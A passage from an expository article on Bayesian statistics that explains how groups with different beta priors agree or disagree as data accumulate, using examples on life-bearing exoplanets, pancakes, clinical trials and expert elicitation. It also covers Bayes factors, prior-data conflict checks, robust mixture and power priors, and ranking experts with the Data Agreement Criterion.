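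They compare five priors. One of them, Beta(2, 3), starts from the uniform prior and adds the Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures. They consider it too optimistic, since nobody could have made the count on a planet without life. At the other extreme is Beta(0.005, 0.005), which expects nearly all planets to have the feature or nearly none. After 40 planets without a detection, the five priors lead to these results:

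| Prior | Posterior mean | Value that the true share has a 99.9% chance of falling below |
|---|---|---|
| Solar System, Beta(2, 3) | 0.044 | 0.19 |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.024 | 0.16 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| All or nothing, Beta(0.005, 0.005) | 0.0001 | 0.03 |

Angerhausen and colleagues conclude that 20 to 50 clear observations would make the results relatively independent of the prior. They estimate that lowering the 99.9% limit to 0.2 takes about 40 planets, and lowering it to 0.1 takes about 80. Some planned surveys may be smaller. The basic design of LIFE, a proposed space telescope, would find about six suitable planets. Under the Jeffreys prior, six failures would show only that the share is below 0.57.

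Their conclusion holds for the upper limit on the share of planets with life, because after 40 planets without life, all five priors rule out a share above one in five. It does not hold for the estimate of that share, which is about 350 times as high under the Solar System prior as under the all-or-nothing prior. For a billion planets, the Solar System prior gives an estimate of 44 million living worlds and the all-or-nothing prior gives about 125,000. Further failures would not reduce the ratio between the estimates, which approaches 400, the ratio of the two priors' values of a, as N grows.

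### A million pancakes without bacon

The same thing happens at the other extreme, when every trial succeeds. *Another Brief Test of Your Bayesian Intuition*, by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and František Bartoš on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, gives another pancake example. Three friends forecast how often Harriet will bake a vegan pancake instead of one with bacon. Alex holds a Beta(300, 3) prior and Bart a Beta(100, 3) prior, so both are confident that nearly all will be vegan. Cedric holds a vague Beta(3, 2) prior. Harriet then bakes millions of pancakes, all of them vegan, and the question is which friend predicted this best.

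Alex's prior gives the highest probability to an unbroken run of successes at first, but Cedric's eventually does. The probability that a Beta(a, b) prior gives to a run of n successes eventually falls in proportion to 1/nᵇ, and b is 2 for Cedric but 3 for Alex and Bart. From the exact formula, Cedric overtakes Bart after about 86,000 pancakes and Alex after about 2.27 million. After that, the ratio of his probability to each of theirs grows without limit.

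Each vegan pancake adds to a but leaves b unchanged, and b controls how fast the curve falls to zero as θ approaches 1. All three friends chose priors with a height of zero at θ = 1, the value the data best support. Alex's curve falls to zero faster than Cedric's there, however many vegan pancakes they observe.

In absolute terms, the friends come to agree. After a million pancakes without bacon, Alex gives the next one about 3 chances in a million of containing bacon and Cedric gives it 2, a difference too small to matter when choosing breakfast. But they still disagree about whether any of the next million will contain bacon. The chance that none will is close to (1/2)ᵇ, where b is 3 for Alex and 2 for Cedric, so Alex gives an 87.5% chance of at least one and Cedric gives 75%. After a billion pancakes without bacon, they would give the same two answers about the next billion.

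Their forecasts therefore never merge. This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins, because each friend gave probability zero to an endless run of vegan pancakes. A panel can have a similar disagreement about rare harms. If no patient has had a certain side effect, members may agree that the next patient is very unlikely to have it and still disagree about whether it will appear when thousands take the drug.

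### Disagreement about the model

Merging brings the members' forecasts together but does not guarantee that they are accurate. In the earlier example, two clinics have response rates of 30% and 90%. If each treats half of the patients, all three members will settle near 0.60 with enough data. If the next hundred patients then all came from the 30% clinic, all three members would expect about 60 responses but see about 30.

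Members who use different models may disagree even after seeing a lot of data. Angerhausen and colleagues consider astronomers who worry that some of the planets recorded as lifeless have life, and they model this by counting a fixed share of the negative results as positive. Suppose one astronomer assumes that 5% of the negative results are mistaken and another assumes 20%. If both start from the Jeffreys prior and a survey finds nothing on 1,000 planets, they estimate the fraction of planets with life at about 0.05 and 0.20. Their estimates would stay there even if the survey found nothing on a million planets, because the number of planets with life that it missed can't be worked out from the number of detections alone.

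Doubts about whether the planets belong in the sample matter less, because if half of them turn out to be irrelevant, the astronomers can survey twice as many. Angerhausen and colleagues found that a 5% rate of mistaken readings weakened their limits more than a 50% rate of irrelevant planets. A panel that expects data to resolve its disagreements should therefore discuss how the trial will record a response, as well as a and b.

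### Why Bayes factors keep the disagreement

Groups that want to test a hypothesis instead of estimating a rate often use a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose the panel tests whether the response rate differs from exactly one half. Each member's prior describes the rates they expect if it does. With the probability under a difference in the numerator, a Bayes factor above 1 favours a difference, and one below 1 favours a rate of exactly one half.

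| Member | Bayes factor after 12 of 20 | Bayes factor after 120 of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Undecided | 0.75 | 10.0 |
| Optimist | 0.35 | 2.5 |

After 200 patients, the members' estimates of the rate are within 0.04 of each other. Yet the undecided member's Bayes factor is 10 to 1 for a difference, while the pessimist's is about 2.6 to 1 for a rate of exactly one half. The ratio of their Bayes factors for a difference has grown from about 11 after 20 patients to about 26.

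An estimate depends on the posterior, which the data increasingly determine as they accumulate. A Bayes factor, however, depends on how well the prior predicted the data, and later data cannot improve an earlier prediction. The pessimist expected a rate near 0.2, so the 120 responses were more probable even under a rate of exactly one half than under the pessimist's prior.

Bayesian Spectacles explains that if the true rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the ratio of two members' Bayes factors levels off as data accumulate, approaching the ratio of the heights of their priors at the true rate. If the true rate is 0.6, the undecided member's prior has a height of 2.09 there and the pessimist's 0.071, so the ratio will settle near 30.

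Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022), in *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, asked six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam what small-to-medium effects look like in their fields. Each used the roulette method and could adjust the fitted curve. For correlations, Expert 1's beta prior was Beta(0.62, 22.44), with a mean of 0.03, and Expert 6's was Beta(8.65, 12.39), with a mean of 0.41. The other four experts' beta priors were fairly similar to one another.

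The team then reanalysed 1,710 published results using these priors and standard default ones. Half were correlations and half were t-tests, which compare averages. For each pair of priors, they counted how often the two Bayes factors led to the same conclusion.

For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of the tests. The lowest agreement was 77.5% for correlations and 87.7% for t-tests, both involving Expert 1. Agreement was lower on whether the evidence was strong, which the team defined as a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10. Many pairs agreed in at least 90% of the tests, but several agreed in 80% or fewer, and the lowest agreement, again involving Expert 1, was 47%. No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

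Expert 1 stood out because their prior was concentrated near zero. Such a prior makes almost the same predictions as the hypothesis of no effect, so the Bayes factor stays close to 1 until the sample is large. The expert may have known something the others did not, or may have misunderstood the task. Stefan and colleagues suggest going back and asking the expert.

Large differences between Bayes factors were often harmless. For a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 260, one expert's prior gave a Bayes factor of 110,157 and another's gave 60,436. Either is overwhelming evidence of a correlation, and their ratio is only 1.8, even though they differ by nearly 50,000. The same ratio would matter much more if the Bayes factors were 7 and 12.6 and the group had promised to act once the Bayes factor reached 10.

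These results probably understate the disagreement a divided panel would face. The psychologists were instructed to assume a small to medium positive effect, which removed much of what experts usually argue about. Our pessimist and optimist, by contrast, disagree about whether the treatment works for most patients.

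## When the data contradict the agreed prior

Suppose a group agrees on the optimist's Beta(16, 4) prior, which has a mean of 0.80, and then only 4 of 20 patients (20%) respond. The posterior is Beta(20, 20), with a mean of 0.50. Neither the prior nor the data suggested a rate near one half, but the posterior probability of a rate below 0.2 is only about 1 in 75,000, and the probability of a rate above 0.8 is the same. The standard deviation falls from 0.087 to 0.078, so the group is more certain of the response rate than it was before it saw the conflicting data.

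The update only adds the observed counts to the prior's parameters, so it makes no adjustment for a conflict between the prior and the data. The strength rises from 20 to 40 whether 4 patients respond or 16. Someone who started with Beta(10, 10) and saw the expected 10 responses in 20 would also end up with Beta(20, 20). *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) gives an example with a Beta(6, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.75. After 12 successes in 16 trials, which matches the prior mean, the posterior is Beta(18, 6). After no successes in 16, it is Beta(6, 18). The two posteriors are mirror images, so they are equally wide.

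Statisticians call such a clash a prior-data conflict. To find one, the group needs a separate calculation.

### Comparing the count with the prior's predictions

The calculation starts from the prior predictive distribution, which is the beta-binomial for a beta prior. The linear pool's new weights came from the same formula. Under Beta(16, 4), the probability of 12 or more responses in 20 is about 95%, and the probability of exactly 4 is 0.000054.

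In a large trial every exact count is improbable, so the probability of a single count is hard to judge on its own. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, add up the probabilities of all counts no more probable than the observed one. Here these are the counts from 0 to 4, and their total, called the tail probability, is 0.000071, or about 1 in 14,000.

One example uses a Beta(5, 20) prior and ten trials. Data simulated with a true rate of 0.9 gave 9 successes and a tail probability of 0.000117, while a true rate of 0.25 gave 1 success and a tail probability of 0.74. Under a uniform prior, all success counts are equally probable, so the tail probability is always 1 and no result can conflict with the prior.

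A small sample can give an extreme proportion by chance, so where the observed proportion falls on the prior curve is not enough to show that the data contradict the prior. For example, if the first patient does not respond, the observed response rate is zero, where the Beta(16, 4) curve has a height of zero. Under the prior, however, that outcome had a 20% chance.

*Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) describes the limit that the tail probability approaches as the trial grows. The limit is the prior probability of all the rates at which the prior curve is no higher than it is at the true rate. If the true rate were 60%, the limit for Beta(16, 4) would be about 0.03. More patients would not make that conflict look stronger, but they would reduce the prior's influence on the posterior.

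Unlike the posterior, the check depends on the plan for ending the trial. Suppose a team with a uniform prior treats patients until one responds, and the first response comes from the twentieth patient. A formula from Evans and Moshonov gives a tail probability of 1/20. If the team had planned from the start to treat twenty patients, the same data would give a tail probability of 1. The posterior is Beta(2, 20) either way. Evans and Moshonov reply that a team waiting for a response has assumed that the rate is not zero, so a uniform prior, which treats rates near zero like any others, does not really suit its model. A group that reports a tail probability should also state its stopping plan.

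*Weak Informativity and the Information in One Prior Relative to Another* (2012) points out that, with continuous measurements, the tail probability can also depend on how the analyst summarises the data. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) proposes a check that avoids this problem, based on how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The problem does not arise with counts of responses.

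### What a small tail probability can mean

The prior may be wrong, but the group should check the records for errors first. If the trial had gone as expected but someone had swapped the codes for responders and non-responders, the data would show exactly 4 responses in 20.

The binomial model may also be wrong. Evans and Moshonov advise checking it first, and they prove that once the count is known, the probabilities of everything else in the data don't depend on the prior. The group can therefore use the order of the responses to test the model separately from the prior. Four responses among 20 patients can occur in 4,845 orders, all equally probable under the binomial model. All four responses come from the first five patients in only 5 of these orders. If the group saw one of those 5, it should suspect that something changed after the fifth patient, such as the batch of the drug.

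Bad luck is a poor explanation here. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of 4 or fewer responses would be about 1 in 70 million, and even at 60% it would be about 1 in 3,000. A tail probability of 0.04 would be much less alarming, because such values occur occasionally even when the prior is sound.

Finally, the prior may have been right about different patients. If the optimist's evidence came from a clinic that selected patients likely to do well, 80% could be accurate there without applying to this trial. The tail probability is 0.000071 under all of these explanations, so the group needs other evidence to choose between them.

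### The diagnostics in bayprior

Penn's bayprior package reports five measures of conflict. By default it treats both the prior and the data as normal curves and calculates

z = (observed proportion − prior mean)/√(prior variance + squared standard error)

The Box p-value, named after the statistician George Box, is the chance of a z at least this far from zero. The S-value is −log₂ of that p-value, in bits, so 4 bits is as surprising as four heads in a row from a fair coin. The surprise index is the number of prior standard deviations between the prior mean and the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one curve approximates another, and the Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two curves overlap.

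In Penn's example the prior has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and 18 of 40 patients respond. The p-value is 0.43, the S-value is 1.2 bits and the overlap is 0.84, so there is no sign of conflict. Penn's table lists the surprise index as 0.786, but that is the value of z and the index formula gives 1.0, so anyone quoting the index should say which value they are using. Penn also stresses that all five measures come from the same distance and spreads. Even if all five indicate a conflict, the group has only one piece of evidence.

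For 4 responses under Beta(16, 4), the normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.0000016, roughly 45 times smaller than the exact tail probability. For 12 responses, its p-value is too large, at 0.15 instead of 0.092. The package has an option to use the exact beta-binomial distribution, and a group with a beta prior and yes-or-no data has no reason to use the approximation instead.

In Penn's worked trial, a p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of conflict. The experts' pooled prior passes, with a p-value of 0.50. A sceptical prior centred on a 20% response rate fails, with a p-value of 0.026. It should fail when 45% of patients respond, because it is meant to stress-test the conclusion. Penn has not yet measured how often the default diagnostics flag a sound prior, but a group can calculate this in advance for the exact check. With a Beta(16, 4) prior and twenty patients, 10 or fewer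 responses give a p-value below 0.05, which would happen 2.6% of the time if response rates followed the prior.

Some diagnostics can miss a severe conflict because they measure how sensitive the posterior is to the data. *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2026) tests one on data from 235 heart transplants, using a prior centred away from the best-fitting value. Narrowing the prior's standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the measure of conflict from 1.9 to 2.7, but narrowing it further to 0.01 lowered the measure to 2.0, because the prior was then so strong that the posterior hardly responded to the data.

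### Mixing in a vague prior

A group can prepare for a clash by building some doubt into its prior. A robust mixture prior gives most of the weight to the agreed curve and the rest to a vague one, for example

0.8 × Beta(16, 4) + 0.2 × Beta(1, 1)

We can read the 0.2 as the probability that the evidence behind Beta(16, 4) does not apply to this trial. After the data, the weights shift towards the component that predicted the count better, as in a linear pool. Beta(16, 4) gave 4 responses a probability of 0.0000545 and the uniform prior gave them 1/21, or 0.0476, so the new weight on Beta(16, 4) is

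0.8 × 0.0000545/(0.8 × 0.0000545 + 0.2 × 0.0476) = 0.0046

Nearly all the weight is now on the uniform component, whose posterior is Beta(5, 17). The mixture's mean is 0.229, close to the observed 0.20.

| Responses in 20 | Mean with Beta(16, 4) alone | New weight on Beta(16, 4) | Mean with the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
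| 12 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

With 10 responses, it is unclear whether the old evidence applies, and the mixture's posterior has a standard deviation of 0.117, compared with 0.074 under the Beta(16, 4) prior alone. When the data agree with the prior, as they do with 16 responses, the mixture's posterior is only slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 0.065 compared with 0.062.

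If the group adopts the mixture, its members have to be willing to defend a different prior opinion. The mixture's mean is 0.74 instead of 0.80, and it gives a 10% chance to a response rate below one half, which Beta(16, 4) practically rules out.

They also have to fix the weights before they see the data. With 4 responses the choice of weight hardly matters, because initial weights of 0.50 and 0.95 on Beta(16, 4) both give a mean of 0.23. With 10 responses, the same weights give 0.53 and 0.63, so a group that chose its weight after seeing the data could get nearly any estimate in between. Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review methods for borrowing from earlier trials and mention one, the self-adapting mixture, that sets the weight from the current outcomes. They classify it as empirical Bayes and exclude it from their comparisons, which cover only priors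 that do not depend on those outcomes.

Penn's software uses a normal curve for the vague component, whatever the family of the agreed prior. In the example with a mean of 0.35, the standard deviation reported for the mixture implies that the vague curve has a standard deviation of about 1. That would put more than half of the curve's probability on response rates below 0 or above 1. A uniform component avoids this.

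### Discounting the earlier evidence

Suppose Beta(16, 4) came from a uniform prior and an earlier clinic where 15 patients responded and 3 did not. A power prior multiplies both counts by a factor between 0 and 1, as the MYPAN specialists in effect did with the MYCYC data. It is called a power prior because this is the same as raising the likelihood of the earlier data to that power. The table gives the results for four factors when 4 of 20 patients respond in the new trial.

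| Factor | Prior | Tail probability | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(16, 4) | 0.00007 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Beta(8.5, 2.5) | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | Beta(4.75, 1.75) | 0.009 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Beta(2.5, 1.3) | 0.05 | 0.27 |

A fixed factor discounts the old evidence by the same amount whether or not the new data agree with it. With a factor of 0.1, the group discards most of the old evidence even if 16 patients respond.

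With the normalised power prior, the factor is unknown and has its own prior, which the data update. If the group considers every factor from 0 to 1 equally likely, 4 responses lower the average factor from 0.5 to about 0.12, and the posterior mean is about 0.28. Chen and colleagues warn that the calculation has to include a normalising constant that changes with the factor. If the analyst leaves it out, a prior on the factor that was meant to be neutral may be informative.

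The group can also keep a set of priors and let their strength vary. Walter and Augustin developed this approach to handle conflict in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*. Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) argue in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* that a strong conflict should leave the posterior less precise than agreement would. Suppose the group allows any mean from 0.7 to 0.9 and any strength from 5 to 20. If 16 of 20 patients respond, the posterior means run from 0.75 to 0.85. If only 4 respond, they run from 0.30 to 0.55, a wider range than that of the prior means.

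*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses this widening as a warning that a robot may be in danger. For our group, the widening resolves the conflict less completely than the mixture does. The range from 0.30 to 0.55 shows the conflict but excludes the observed rate of 0.20, because every prior in the set still has a mean of at least 0.7 and a strength of at least 5.

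### Ranking the members after the trial

Once the data are in, a group may want to know whose prior was best. The Data Agreement Criterion (DAC), which Nicolas Bousquet proposed in 2008, starts with a benchmark prior that contains very little information and updates it on the data. The result represents someone who has learned only from the data. The criterion then measures how much information we would lose by replacing this benchmark posterior with a member's prior:

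KL(p, q) = ∫ p(θ) log[p(θ)/q(θ)] dθ

DAC = KL(benchmark posterior, member's prior)/KL(benchmark posterior, benchmark prior)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. A score above 1 means the member's prior was further from the data than the benchmark prior was.

In *Using the Data Agreement Criterion to Rank Experts' Beliefs* (2018), Veen, Stoel and colleagues asked four directors of a large financial institution to predict the average turnover per professional in the first quarter of 2016, then scored the predictions against the figures for 104 professionals. The fourth director did best, with a score of 0.07. The others scored 0.56, 1.12 and 2.26.

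The first two directors had almost the same best guess, and both guessed too low. The second had a narrower prior and so scored twice as badly on the DAC, but a Bayes factor slightly favoured that director, by 1.22 to 1. Veen and colleagues prefer the DAC because it penalises overconfidence more severely. In our panel's trial, for example, someone certain that the rate was exactly 0.6 would have given 12 responses in 20 the highest possible probability, but their DAC score would have been infinite.

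Whether a prior counts as conflicting with the data under the cutoff of 1 depends on the benchmark. With a uniform benchmark from 0 to 5, the second and third directors' priors conflicted with the data. With a much vaguer normal benchmark, neither did, although the ranking of the directors was the same. Veen and colleagues therefore suggest leaving out the benchmark unless it is meaningful in itself, and comparing the experts only with one another.

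Here are the panel's priors after the original result of 12 responses in 20, with a uniform benchmark:

| Prior | Tail probability | DAC |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, Beta(2, 8) | 0.018 | 4.20 |
| Undecided, Beta(5, 5) | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Optimist, Beta(16, 4) | 0.092 | 2.47 |
| Consensus, Beta(4, 4) | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The optimist's prior passes the tail check at 0.05 because twelve responses were not very surprising under it. But its DAC is well above 1 because a uniform prior would have been closer to what the data support.

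The undecided member ranks first but picked a half only for lack of a better idea, so the ranking is weak evidence of expertise. If 14 patients had responded instead of 12, the optimist would have ranked first, with 0.83 against the undecided member's 0.90. A true rate of 60% would produce 14 or more responses a quarter of the time. Veen and colleagues argue that unusual data do not excuse an expert, who should have considered them possible. That is reasonable when a prior practically ruled out the observed result, but it does not help to separate two members whose order would change with two more responses.

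One trial gives each member one score, and finding out who is reliably better would take many predictions. Veen and colleagues also suggest that members explain their reasoning to one another in light of the result, which is more useful for a small group. Their third director, for instance, could ask why the others had all expected a higher turnover.

### Whether the group may change its prior

If the members cannot believe the Beta(20, 20) posterior, then Beta(16, 4) probably never fully described their beliefs. If they had allowed a 1% chance that their evidence did not apply, and had given that weight to a uniform prior, the posterior mean after 4 responses would be 0.26. Even a chance of 1 in 1,000 would have lowered it to 0.37. The mean would have stayed near 0.50 only if they had been much surer than that, and few people are. Revising the prior may therefore bring it closer to what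 the members believed all along.

But nobody can verify this afterwards, and a group that simply dislikes its result can make the same argument. Evans and Moshonov thought that any simple change to a prior to avoid a conflict was hard to justify scientifically, and they preferred to collect more data. If the response rate stayed at 20%, it would take about 210 patients for the peak of the posterior based on a Beta(16, 4) prior to come within 0.05 of the observed rate.

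When more data are not available, they suggest comparing the conclusions with those from a noninformative prior, and ignoring the conflict if the difference has no practical importance. After 4 responses, the probability that more than half of all patients would respond is 50% under the agreed prior and 0.4% under the uniform prior. Both are below the panel's 80% threshold, so the group would not recommend a larger trial. A milder conflict can matter more. After 10 responses, the probability is 97% under the agreed prior, 75% under the mixture and 50% under the uniform prior, so the group would recommend a larger trial only under the agreed prior.

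*The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019) is more permissive. It allows a group to replace a conflicting prior by moving through a series of ever weaker priors until the conflict disappears, and argues that the final prior does not, strictly speaking, depend on the data. With the four power priors above as the series and a threshold of 0.05, the group would stop at a factor of 0.1 and report a mean of 0.27. If the group had written down the series beforehand, this would be much better than improvising. But the stopping point still depends on the data, since the group would have kept Beta(16, 4) after 16 responses.

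Weakening the prior also has a drawback in hypothesis tests. *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that making a prior diffuse to avoid conflict introduces bias. A very diffuse prior under the alternative hypothesis spreads probability over so many possible results that each gets very little. The data can then seem to favour an exact hypothesis, such as no effect, mainly for that reason.

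A group that revises its prior should report the tail probability, the original and revised analyses, and the evidence for the change. Readers should be able to check that evidence, as in "The clinic behind our prior excluded severely ill patients, who made up half of this trial." Writing that "the prior turned out to be too optimistic" only repeats the result.

The group may also keep its prior. Evans and Moshonov accept that people need not abandon a prior that expresses their beliefs when the data conflict with it, but they consider the conflict worth reporting to readers who may not share those beliefs.
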